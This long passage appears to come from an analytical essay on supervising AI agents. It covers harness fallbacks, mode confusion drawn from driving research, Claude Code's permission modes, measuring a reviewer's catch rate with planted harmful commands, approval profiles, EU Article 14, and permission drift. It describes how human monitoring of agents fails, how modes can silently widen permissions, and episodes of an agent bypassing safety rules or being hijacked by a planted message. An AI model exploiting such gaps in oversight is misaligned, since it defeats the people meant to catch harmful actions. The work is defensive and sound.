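Halting everything is the easiest fallback to build, but it can do harm even when the data stays consistent. Suppose the agent has five jobs one night. It copies old orders to an archive, checks the copy, deletes the originals, rebuilds an index of the remaining orders, and prepares a list of addresses for the next morning's deliveries. With no administrator on duty, the harness blocks the deletion. If it also halts the other jobs, the drivers won't have their address list in the morning.

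A narrower response is to hold only the steps that need the blocked step's result, directly or through other steps, and let the rest continue. To do this, the harness keeps a record of which steps need the results of which others. Here it would hold the deletion and the index but allow the archive, the check and the delivery list. If it had blocked the archive copy instead, it would have held everything except the list.

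The record of dependencies has to be right. If the agent writes it and omits a dependency, a step that should wait could run too early. The harness can derive part of the record by noting which tables each step reads and changes, but this misses dependencies outside the database. For example, an email telling customers that the company has removed their old orders doesn't read or change any table, but it would be false if the deletion had not happened.

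Whether other work can continue also depends on why the harness blocked a step. If the reason is that an administrator is absent, work on the delivery list can continue, because the absence is no evidence that the list is wrong. If the reason is that a planted message appears to have taken control of the agent, every later step is suspect, including those that share no data with the blocked one. The harness should then stop the agent completely and run only the scripts that a person approved before the message arrived.

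## Keeping people aware of which mode is active

If an agent's permissions depend on how closely it is monitored, they may change several times a day, and the administrator has to keep track of the changes. The database agent might ask her to approve deletions in the morning, rely on an automated check while she is in a meeting, and switch to read-only access when she goes home. Each change affects what she has to do as well as what the agent may do. If she misses one, she may wait for an approval prompt that the agent won't send.

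Such a mistake lowers m even when she is alert. Suppose she stops 90% of harmful deletions when she knows which mode the agent is in, and none when she wrongly believes the agent will ask her first. If she is wrong a tenth of the time, m falls to 0.81. The share of harm that gets through rises from 10% to 19%, and under the rule linking permitted actions to monitoring, the weekly limit would fall from 500 deletions to about 263.

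### How pilots lose track of a mode

*Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2024) summarises some of the cockpit research on mode confusion. Pilots need to recognise which state the automation is in, but they don't need to know every detail of what it is doing at every moment. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who wrote about mode errors in the 1990s, defined mode awareness as knowing which automation is active, how it performs and what one's own tasks are. Pilots who lose this awareness experience "automation surprise", and wonder what the aircraft is doing, why, and what it will do next.

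People often lose track of the mode when it changes indirectly, either because the system has met some condition or because a command had a side effect. For example, an autopilot climbing to 10,000 feet switches to holding that altitude when it arrives, without anyone pressing a button. If the only sign is a new label on a crowded display, the pilots may overlook it. They then predict the aircraft's behaviour from the old mode and may give a command that is wrong in the new one.

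Kim and colleagues expect amateur drivers to have more trouble than professional pilots keeping track of which mode is active. Most people who supervise agents are more like the drivers, since nobody has trained them on the modes.

### Steering that switched off unnoticed

The 111 Autopilot crashes in which drivers had apparently switched off the automatic steering without noticing were much alike. The driver turned the wheel with enough force to cancel the automatic steering, but the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed, so little may have seemed different until it drifted out of its lane. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the override. The 55 crashes caused one known injury, and none of the 111 was fatal.

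NHTSA could not observe what the drivers believed. For the other 56 crashes, it relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions and had video and data logs for only some. It blamed a combination of disengaged drivers and Autopilot's design. The two are hard to separate, because a driver watching the road would have seen the car leave its lane whichever mode it was in. Five seconds is also very little time to notice a change, work out what it means and steer.

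A survey suggests that these drivers probably knew the rule they had triggered. Kim and colleagues asked 838 people, mostly in the United States and Britain, who would control a partly automated car's steering, speed and distance after the driver intervened. If the driver turned the wheel, 93.9% expected the driver to be steering afterwards. If the Autopilot drivers shared that expectation, they didn't notice that their own hands had just overridden the system. Training could teach drivers the rule, but would help them less with noticing that they had triggered an override.

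People were much more divided about speed. After the driver turned the wheel, 46.1% expected the driver to take over the speed as well, but the automation would have kept control of it in all nine car brands compared. On average, fewer than 3% of answers were "I don't know", so many people were wrong without realising it. Respondents also expected more advanced automation to keep more of the task. After the driver braked, 76.9% thought the driver would be steering a partly automated car, but only 51.9% thought so for a car with Level 3 automation.

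The survey questions were about a generic car, so some of the disagreement may reflect experience with different brands. The question of who would mainly perform each task is also ambiguous when a car only assists with the steering. The results are still good evidence that people have different expectations about what happens when an intervention cancels half of the automation. An agent can create the same difficulty if a user takes back control of database commands while the agent keeps sending emails.

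### What sixteen drivers did on the road

Kim and colleagues also observed 16 people in a modified Volvo that offered manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3. After an explanation of both systems, each participant drove for about 45 minutes on a city highway in Gothenburg. A researcher hidden in the back seat did the Level 3 driving. Each participant used one display on the way out and a different one on the way back.

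| What drivers did | Times with display A | Times with display B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off Level 2 by accident | 4 | 2 |
| Tried to start Level 3 outside its domain | 16 | 3 |
| Took their hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Were unsure of the mode after Level 3 handed back control | 0 | 3 |

Five drivers took their hands off the wheel in Level 2, which required them to hold it. Three were confused after Level 3 ended, each at the first handover. Two of the three had expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using before, but it switched to manual. The paper gives two conflicting figures, four and 15, for the number of drivers who tried to start Level 3 outside its domain.

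Display B was a redesign meant to explain the driver's responsibilities more clearly. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) analysed the same drives, found errors with both displays, and concluded that drivers' preconceptions about the automation were a major cause. Nearly all of display B's apparent improvement in the table is in attempts to start Level 3 outside its domain, which Kim and colleagues attribute to trial and error, not to the display. Excluding those attempts, there were 15 incidents with display A and 17 with display B. There were too few drivers for that difference to be meaningful, but it gives no sign that the redesign solved the problem.

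Sixteen short drives cannot show how often mode confusion leads to a crash, or whether it fades with months of use. The study also did not compare a car with several modes to a car with one. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which drivers who alternated between Levels 2 and 3 made more mode errors than drivers who had only one automated mode. That is more direct evidence that a scope with many modes creates problems of its own.

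### Confused, or just not watching

Some people know which mode is active but still neglect their monitoring. *Mode errors and intentional violations in visual monitoring* tracked the eyes of 30 people during a 60-minute simulator drive. They monitored the car much less when it was in Level 2, and even less the longer it ran without trouble. In interviews afterwards, more than half said they had known the car was in Level 2 and needed monitoring. Their problem was overreliance, which a clearer mode display would not have fixed.

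Researchers disagree about how to tell whether a driver is confused about the mode. Many studies infer this from behaviour, counting drivers as aware of the mode if they act appropriately for it and confused if they don't. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* objects that other causes can produce the same behaviour, and recommends combining several measures. The Gothenburg drivers who let go of the wheel in Level 2 may have mistaken it for Level 3, but they may also have misunderstood the instructions or wanted to test the car. In two of the 11 cases, their hands hovered near the wheel, which looks more like testing. Interviews can also mislead, because people may not remember what they believed twenty minutes earlier, or may prefer to say that they knew which mode was active.

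A company has the same difficulty when an administrator approves a planted harmful command in three seconds. She may think the automated check has already cleared it, or she may know it hasn't but be tired. In the first case the company should fix how the screen shows the mode, and in the second it should send her fewer prompts. Right after some of the planted commands, the harness could display the question "Who else was checking this?" It has the correct answer, so it can score hers, which is easier than finding out what a driver believed. The question would also remind her of the mode, so the company should use it rarely.

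### What users of agents get wrong

Nobody appears to have measured how often people mistake an agent's mode, so any estimate rests on analogy with cars and aircraft. But incident reports do show people relying on agent controls that cover less than they think.

In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) ranked 1,161 public reports about three coding agents and reconstructed 30 episodes in which an agent or its controls did something the user did not expect. In 17 of them, a control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. In only three, the user had understood the control correctly but it failed.

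One user of OpenAI's Codex had given the agent full access and told it never to ask for approval, but it refused deletions the user had authorised because a hidden per-task setting overrode the visible one. In another product, a "demo mode" for screen sharing turned off a user's project permissions for three days while the tool's diagnostic reported no problem.

A third episode resembles the indirect changes in cockpits. A Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project's subfolders, and the rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with a particular tool. In auto mode, the agent had instructions to prefer shell commands, so it edited files without loading the rules. One command corrupted a file, and the user found out days later, after the damage had reached the backups. The user could have known that the agent was in auto mode without knowing that this mode bypassed the rules.

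No report described anyone noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 of the 30 episodes the user noticed only after the damage was done. This is partly because Yan looked for episodes in which something had gone wrong, and people seldom report a mistake they caught in time. One researcher coded all the episodes, and Yan warns against reading the counts as rates.

Some users don't even know what their system can do. One developer in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) was alarmed to realise, only during a coding session, that his agent could run scripts on his computer. Car owners make similar mistakes. In *Do I have it?* (2026), Mohammad, Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,487 Americans whose cars came with adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance as standard. They found that 17.1% thought their car lacked adaptive cruise control and 29.4% thought it lacked lane-keeping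 assistance.

An agent's work gives few clues to its mode, since a finished piece of code looks the same whether someone approved every step or no one approved any. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can see, such as outputs, changes and logs.

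### Where a coding agent's modes invite mistakes

Claude Code shows its current mode in a status bar, but the modes' names and behavior could still mislead people. Anthropic's documentation says that the settings file calls Manual mode "default", although interactive sessions now start in auto mode by default. The "don't ask" mode sounds permissive, but it refuses every action that would otherwise need a prompt, unless an add-on approves it. In most sessions, plan mode blocks edits until the user approves a plan, but in a terminal session where bypass mode is available, it doesn't enforce that block, and any edit the agent attempts while planning runs without a prompt.

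Some approvals also change the mode. Pressing Shift+Tab normally moves to the next mode, but when a finished plan is waiting for approval, it approves the plan, which also changes the mode, sometimes to auto. When the agent asks to run a shell command, one of the answers both approves that command and switches the whole session to auto mode. The menu text is clear about this, but a developer who is thinking about the command may miss the part about the mode.

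Agents can start sub-agents to do parts of a job, and these don't always run in the mode set for them. In Anthropic's toolkit for developers, sub-agents inherit the parent's mode if it is auto, bypass, or the mode that accepts file edits. Suppose an administrator configures a clean-up sub-agent to ask before every change and later starts the main agent in auto mode. Claude Code ignores the sub-agent's setting, so the sub-agent will not ask her, although the automated check will review its actions. Inheritance is simple to explain, but here it replaces a cautious setting with a looser one that she didn't choose for that job.

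The problem grows when one person runs several agents. If she has a 95% chance of being right about each agent's mode, and her mistakes are independent, she has a 77% chance of being right about all of them with five agents and a 60% chance with ten. Her mistakes may not be independent, though, since a person who misunderstands what auto mode does will be wrong about every agent in it.

Updates can change the mode too. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, terminal users had to enable it with a command before they could select it. Terminal sessions now start in auto mode unless the user or the organisation has chosen otherwise. Claude Code shows a notice at the top of the session only the first time this happens. A developer who misses it may keep expecting a prompt before each risky command. The same agent can also start in different modes on two computers with different versions of the software.

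This change may well have made most users safer, since the automated check did far better than the human testers in Anthropic's study. The few users who were reading every command have the most to lose, because they may have lost a strong monitor without knowing it. Anthropic partly protects them by keeping any other starting mode they had already set, but that doesn't help someone who relied on the old default.

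### Remedies and what they cost

Offering fewer modes is the most direct remedy. Mohammad and colleagues call it intuitive but consider strict limits impractical for cars, because regulations and manufacturers' designs vary so much. A company that runs its own agents, however, can disable the modes it doesn't want. The drawback is a poor fit between the modes and the work. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that gave them little insight or control. An administrator with only those options may use the looser automatic reviewer for everything to avoid the prompts.

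Showing which mode is active is easy, but the driving evidence suggests that it helps less than designers hope. Kim and colleagues cite a road study in which drivers failed to notice that they had switched the automation off, even though the car gave a visual signal and a sound. A message that states the consequences, such as "Deletions will run without asking you until 4 p.m.", would probably help an administrator more than a label such as "auto mode on". Yan recommends showing, when a person hands over a task, which component enforces a limit, what it covers and what could switch it off. But each addition gives people more to read, and some of the Gothenburg drivers worried that detailed displays would distract them.

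The harness should also never widen an agent's permissions silently. It can narrow them by itself, because a user who misses that change will at worst find an unfinished job. A person should have to knowingly approve a wider mode, whether the change comes from an update, a parent agent or a better test result. Claude Code already restricts its loosest mode, bypass, which a user can't enter unless the session started with it enabled. The drawback is that people will keep old settings out of habit, including some that are less safe than the new ones.

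Narrowing an agent's scope can give the person monitoring it more to do. If the automated check fails and the harness starts sending every deletion to the administrator, the agent has less freedom, but the administrator goes from being on call to being the only monitor. A driver's role changes in the same way when a Level 3 car hands back control. The harness should hold the deletions until the administrator confirms that she has taken over.

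Asking users to confirm when they enter a mode protects against a mistaken key press or a misread menu. Claude Code doesn't ask for confirmation when a user cycles into auto mode. It shows a warning the first time someone starts an interactive session with bypass mode enabled, but normally skips it in later sessions once the user has accepted. Repeating the warning each time would soon train people to dismiss it. The harness could instead ask how long the mode should last and what the agent will be working on, which is harder to answer by reflex. Answering takes a few seconds, which is acceptable if the mode changes twice a day but a serious nuisance if it changes every ten minutes.

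Automatic expiry helps when someone forgets the mode hours later, which no confirmation can do. Suppose the administrator switches to auto mode at 10 a.m. for a half-hour job and doesn't remember to switch back until 4 p.m. The agent spends five and a half hours in a mode she no longer meant to use. If the mode had expired after an hour, the agent would have spent only half an hour in it unintentionally. Because nobody commands the change when it happens, expiry should lead only to a narrower mode and come with a warning. It can also interrupt useful work.

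### Fine limits and few modes

The evidence on mode confusion favours a few coarse modes, while a formal tie between permissions and monitoring seems to call for finely graded scope, since every change in m justifies a slightly different limit. These demands conflict less than they seem to, because many limits can change without changing anyone's job. For example, the administrator reads the prompts exactly as before if the agent's weekly cap falls from 90 deletions to 80. But she needs to know if deletions stop producing prompts, because that changes her job.

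The company could therefore adjust the numbers as finely as its measurements allow and keep only three modes for the database agent. In the first, the administrator approves risky deletions. In the second, the automated check reviews them and she answers when it needs her input. In the third, the agent can only read. The company could name the modes after the person's role, such as "you approve" and "you are on call", as Feng and colleagues do for the levels they propose.

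Some evidence also suggests that more detailed control does not necessarily give people more protection. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that the participants wrote blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review each one. A person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions at the time. The experiment did not test limits that a company sets from measured m.

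When monitoring strength is close to the boundary between two coarse modes, chance variation in test results can switch the mode back and forth. Suppose the company allows the "on call" mode only when tests put m at 0.9 or more, and the true value is exactly 0.9. In a round of 100 tests, the result will fall below 0.9 about 42% of the time, so the mode would keep changing while the monitoring stayed the same. If the company instead withdrew the mode only when the result fell below 0.85, chance alone would trigger a change in about 4% of rounds. However, the company would be slower to detect a real decline, because more than half of rounds would miss a fall to 0.85. In the meantime, the company can base the weekly cap on the lower estimate, since a smaller cap doesn't require anyone to learn a new job.

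## Approving the match and changing it after deployment

A manager who approves an agent accepts some harm on behalf of the company and its customers. The manager needs evidence that the agent's limits fit its monitoring, and a way to withdraw the approval when they no longer do.

### What the approver should see

Suppose the team that uses the database agent asks permission for 200 deletions a week. Before approving this, the manager should see a file that contains the agent's domain, written as conditions that software can test, and the failure analysis, including the trials used to estimate the agent's error rate. The file should also include the administrator's m with its interval, the calculation of the limit from these figures, and the results of the fallback tests. It should include the name of the one person who is responsible for the limits and the date on which they expire.

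The manager can check the calculation by hand. The agent completed 3,000 trials without harm, so at most about one deletion in 1,000 is harmful. The administrator caught 95 of 100 planted commands, which puts m between 0.89 and 0.98. With the most pessimistic values, 200 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.89) = 0.022 harmful deletions get through each week, or about one a year. That is below the 0.05 a week the company tolerates. If the file gave m as "95%" without the number of tests, the manager couldn't tell whether the limit was safe.

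The fallback tests deserve as much attention as the arithmetic. Someone should have signed the administrator out at every stage of a migration, including halfway through the switch between tables, and recorded the state in which the agent stopped. A test that interrupts the agent only between batches would miss the switch, when stopping is dangerous.

Nobody can measure m on a new agent's real work before it has done any, so the company could approve the agent in two steps. The first approval would treat m as zero and allow 50 deletions a week, the limit with no monitoring. The administrator would still read the prompts, so the actual harm should be lower than the level the manager has accepted. Once the administrator had answered enough planted commands to measure m, the manager could consider the request for 200.

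When an expiry date passes, the agent's login stops allowing deletions even if everyone has forgotten the date, whereas a forgotten review leaves the agent's permissions in place. Expiry can interrupt useful work, and busy managers may renew the permissions without reading the file. The company can reduce the interruption by lowering the limit to 50 deletions on the expiry date instead of stopping the agent.

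### The World Economic Forum's authorization profile

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, offers a form for this kind of approval, called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. The profile is a living document that covers one agent in one workflow. It has seven sections, each with a test for completeness. The agent cannot go from design to live operation until the people responsible have approved the relevant sections. The table shows the profile filled in for the database agent.

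| Section | Entry for the database agent | What the approver should still ask |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Deletes old customer records, never touches payroll, and has a named deployment owner | Could software test whether a record is "old"? |
| B. Operating context | The production server, the test copy, and the customer, order and delivery tables | Which of these conditions does the harness check before each deletion? |
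| C. Authority and consequential events | Deletions need the administrator's approval, and the agent may never delete a backup | What share of harmful deletions does she stop? |
| D. Controls and enforcement | A login that cannot reach the backups, and tested ways to pause the agent and revoke its access | Is the agent's stopping point safe at every stage of a migration? |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | 3,000 trials without harm, and the results required before the agent may do more | Do those results include hers? |
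| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | A record of every deletion, who approved it and what followed | Does anyone check approved deletions for mistakes? |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization cadence | Signatures from the deployment owner and the risk owner, with a review every six months | What happens if nobody holds the review? |

The profile has strong enforcement requirements. Every limit on the agent's authority needs a technical control, and the company must show that the agent cannot bypass these controls in normal operation. Test results must be linked to a specific system configuration, so a team can't reuse an old model's results for a new model without anyone noticing. When one agent calls another, the called agent has only the permissions they share, so an agent can't gain authority by delegating.

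The profile does not measure how well the human supervisor catches harmful actions. The World Economic Forum recognises that supervisors get tired, defer to the agent and may not be able to judge complex actions. It recommends rotating approvers and running regular exercises on cases with known answers. Those exercises would produce an estimate of m, but none of the completion tests requires one, and no limit depends on it. Two companies could complete the same profile and give their agents the same authority even if one company's reviewer stops 90% of harmful deletions and the other's stops 14%.

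### What Article 14 requires

The World Economic Forum suggests that parts of the profile can serve as evidence of compliance with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to carry out.

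The people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

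For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and many agents are not high-risk. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a system can qualify as high-risk either by being a product, or a safety component of one, under certain EU product laws, or by having an intended use in one of eight areas that include education and the administration of justice. Nannini and colleagues apply these criteria to common types of agent. Their high-risk list includes an agent that ranks job applicants and a finance agent that assesses people's creditworthiness, but not a coding agent or an ordinary customer-service agent. The database agent would probably fall outside Article 14 as well, although it can destroy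 thousands of customers' records.

Article 14 does not apply yet either. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed it when they took effect six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The amendments did not change Article 14's wording.

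Companies will look to a technical standard, because the Act presumes that a system complies if it follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft, which the German standards body DIN published in August 2026 and opened to public comment until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes the time a person has to react, overload, cases where nobody can technically intervene in real time, and testing for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Such tests could yield a value for m if the final version requires a catch rate, not just proof of staff training.

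The way standards bodies write these documents is in dispute. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Commission was asked to make the process more open. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published its own guideline on Article 14.

Article 14 requires stronger oversight for a riskier or more autonomous system, but it does not formally tie permitted actions to monitoring. It sets no level of oversight, does not require anyone to measure how many harmful actions the overseers stop, and does not narrow what the system may do if they start stopping fewer. A company could give its staff a clear display, a stop button and a day of training, and they might still approve 86% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did. A regulator could reply that these staff do not oversee the system "effectively",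 but without an agreed measure the dispute would be hard to settle.

### Whether the law should require a formal tie

One reason for a mandate is that customers cannot check the administrator's catch rate before they hand over their records. Another is that a company that voluntarily narrows its agent's scope may lose business to one that doesn't. These are ordinary reasons for regulation, and they are stronger here because outsiders cannot tell weak monitoring from strong monitoring.

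A measured m would also be harder to satisfy on paper than a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that a checklist based on Article 14 would be simple to apply but might do little to reduce risk. Nobody could write a complete checklist, because there is no end to the possible requirements, such as those on skills or shift length. A catch rate depends on all these things, so a regulator who measured it would not have to list them.

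The main argument against a mandate is the burden it would place on companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are already too heavy and that the Omnibus delayed them without fixing this. Planted tests would add to the burden, especially for small companies. A bank with 50 reviewers could collect 100 test results in a few days, while a company with one administrator would need about five months at five tests a week.

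The method is also immature. There is no agreed way to choose the planted commands, and the choice largely determines the result. If a company's right to sell a product depended on the score, it would have a strong incentive to choose easy ones. Gardhouse and colleagues raise the broader problem that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries and a fairly stable level of risk after deployment. An agent that gains new tools and instructions every month does not fit that assumption, and a legally certified m could be out of date within weeks.

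A mandate would also make little difference for actions that need no monitoring or that no achievable m could justify. It would matter most for actions in between, such as emailing every customer or correcting thousands of accounts. Regulators could begin with these by requiring companies to measure m and disclose it with its interval, without prescribing a formula. That would cost less than a full mandate and would produce the evidence needed to decide whether to impose a formula.

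### How people loosen permissions

Users may gradually change whatever arrangement a manager approves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

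Command-line users loosened permissions in a similar way, and nearly half had written broad shell rules by June 2026. According to Anthropic, the share of users with a rule allowing shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had either bypassed all permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Anthropic interprets the February figures as a change in users' strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this interpretation, people learn to direct their attention better, and a company that requires approval for every command forces experienced users to work like beginners.

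The data partly support that, since more interruptions suggest that experienced users haven't simply stopped watching the agent. But the reasons for interrupting were mostly practical. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A user who interrupts because the agent has misunderstood the design might not notice that it is about to delete a folder.

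The interruption rate is also too low to be reassuring by itself. If experienced users interrupt 9% of all turns, reaching an m of 0.5 would require them to be more than five times as likely to interrupt a harmful turn as an average one. They would also have to interrupt before the damage was done, without an approval prompt to pause the agent.

The comparison also covers only accounts opened after mid-September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was averaging about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the start, so the figures don't show how much a typical person's habits change.

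Each explanation is probably true of different work. Letting an agent edit code freely is sensible if the user can undo every edit and reads the result. The shell rules are harder to defend, since a rule that allows any Python script also allows the rare one that wipes a server. A company could find out which explanation fits its own staff by planting harmful actions in the sessions of new and experienced users and comparing how many each group stops in time.

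When a user loosens a setting, the original approval no longer covers the agent, even if the user's judgement is good. The manager approved an agent that asks before it deletes anything. If the administrator has since clicked "don't ask again", the agent can delete things without asking, which nobody has approved. Anthropic lets a company's administrators set the starting mode for everyone. A company should also have software compare the current settings with the signed file every day, and restore the approved settings or alert the owner if they differ.

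### Whether overseeing an agent erodes the ability to oversee it

Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the work of supervising agents wears away the skills that supervision needs. Unlike loosened settings, this change would not show up in a settings file.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, so the operator is least prepared for the rare emergency in which the machine needs help. An administrator who once wrote every clean-up command herself knew which tables other programs depended on. After a year of reading the agent's commands instead, she may remember less of this, and a colleague who joined after the agent may never have learned it.

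This erosion differs from tiredness because lost knowledge of the database would not come back overnight. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, but a night's sleep would presumably reverse most of that decline.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research finding that people who use automated systems for long periods lose skills and become less vigilant. In one study they cite, experienced developers overseeing coding agents took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite early research on essay writing, which found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model, and reports from developers who find it hard to stay engaged while an agent works.

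This evidence makes the claim plausible but doesn't establish it. Writing an essay with a chatbot differs from checking an agent's commands, and reduced connectivity during the task doesn't show a lasting loss of ability. The developers' shortcuts show that their oversight was weak, but not that it used to be better. A study is still needed to measure the m of the same people over a year or more, ideally alongside colleagues who kept doing the work by hand.

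Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for someone to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. They also doubt that people can adapt quickly enough, because agents' abilities change so fast. They seem right about the difficulty of the task, but better screens and training might still make up for some of the lost practice.

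A company would have difficulty detecting a slow decline. If the administrator's m fell from 0.95 to 0.90 in a year, twice as many harmful deletions would get through. But 95 catches in 100 tests give an interval of 0.89 to 0.98, and 90 catches give 0.82 to 0.95, so both results could easily come from someone whose ability hadn't changed. This is a good reason for approvals to expire even when nothing seems to have gone wrong.

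Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies including regular practice without the agent, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and asking people to record their own decision before they see the agent's. The administrator might do the clean-up by hand one day a month. This would reduce the agent's working time by about 5%, but it would also mean that somebody still knows how to do the job if the agent has to stop.

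### What record would justify wider scope

Many developers, researchers and public bodies now hold that an agent should earn its autonomy. The agent needs frequent approvals at first, and the company relaxes them as the agent proves reliable, while still matching checks to each action's risk and reversibility. The World Economic Forum also takes this approach and compares it to taking on a new employee, but cautions that an agent has no legal status, moral responsibility or reputation to protect. Unlike an employee, an agent can also change suddenly when its developer replaces the model.

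A company should not widen an agent's permissions on the basis of its approval record alone. If a tired administrator approves everything, the agent will appear to have made no mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers who train models on such approvals could teach them to produce confident summaries that people approve without checking. A company that widens permissions because of these approvals would also be rewarding the agent for its monitor's inattention. Someone other than the administrator should check a random sample of the approved actions for unreported harm.

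The record should also come from the model, tools and instructions the company will use, and from the work it wants to permit. For a new kind of action, the company can have the agent propose it for some weeks without carrying it out, while someone checks the proposals.

The required length of the record depends on what the team is asking for. Suppose it wants to go from 200 deletions a week to 1,000. With m at 0.89, the harmful share of deletions would have to be below about one in 2,200, and showing this takes about 6,600 trials without harm. The agent already has 3,000 of these, and the rest would take 18 weeks at 200 deletions a week.

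The team could try to prove better monitoring instead. If the agent's error rate stayed at one in 1,000, the administrator would need an m of at least 0.95, which she could show by catching 59 planted commands in a row. That would take only 12 weeks, but if her true m is 0.95, she has about a 5% chance of catching all 59. This option would not be available at a company that caps the limit at ten times the unmonitored limit to discourage inflated scores.

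Earned autonomy can also weaken the monitoring it depends on. As an agent improves, its monitor sees fewer errors, gets less practice and may become worse at spotting them. Suppose the harmful share of deletions falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. If m stays at 0.9, the limit rises from 500 deletions a week to 5,000. If m falls to 0.5, the limit rises only to 1,000. The company should therefore measure m again at each request, using the number of prompts the administrator would face under the new limit.

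### Events that should narrow the scope at once

The company can wait for evidence before widening the agent's limits, but some events immediately make the existing evidence unreliable. It should decide in advance how each of these events will change the limits, so that nobody has to argue about it when one occurs.

| Event | Why the old approval no longer holds | Limit until someone approves a new one |
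|---|---|---|
| A new model | Its error rate is unknown, and its mistakes may look different to the administrator | No deletions until the agent has repeated the trials on a test copy |
| A new tool | The domain and the failure analysis leave it out | The new tool stays off, and existing work continues |
| An incident | At least one assumption in the file was wrong | Read-only access until someone finds the cause |
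| A lower m | More harm gets through at the same number of deletions | A new limit, based on the lower end of the new interval |
| The reviewer leaves | The measured m was hers | 50 deletions a week, as if nobody were monitoring |

The World Economic Forum has a similar list, which covers incidents, changes in the agent's behaviour, and changes to its scope, context, tools, authority or risk. It leaves teams to judge whether a change of model affects what they authorised. That is risky because a new model can make the error rate in the file meaningless even if every written permission stays the same. The list omits the departure of a reviewer because the Forum's approach does not measure reviewers.

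Some events need only a modest response. If the administrator catches only 80 of her next 100 planted commands, the lower end of the interval falls to about 0.71, and the limit drops from 200 deletions a week to roughly 170. If she leaves, the team loses more deletions at first but can recover quickly. If her successor catches 11 out of 11 planted commands, the company can be 95% confident that the new m is at least 0.75, which is enough to restore the limit of 200. At five tests a week, that takes just over two weeks.

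Incidents should include near misses, such as a harmful deletion that the administrator stopped only because she happened to recognise a customer's name. Each incident should also lead to a test of the fix, since a fix can be in place without ending the problem, as the crashes after Tesla's Autopilot recall showed. Staff may hesitate to report near misses if each report means losing the agent for a week. The company can reduce that reluctance by suspending only the type of action involved, and by letting the agent resume it as soon as the owner has found the cause and someone has tested the fix.
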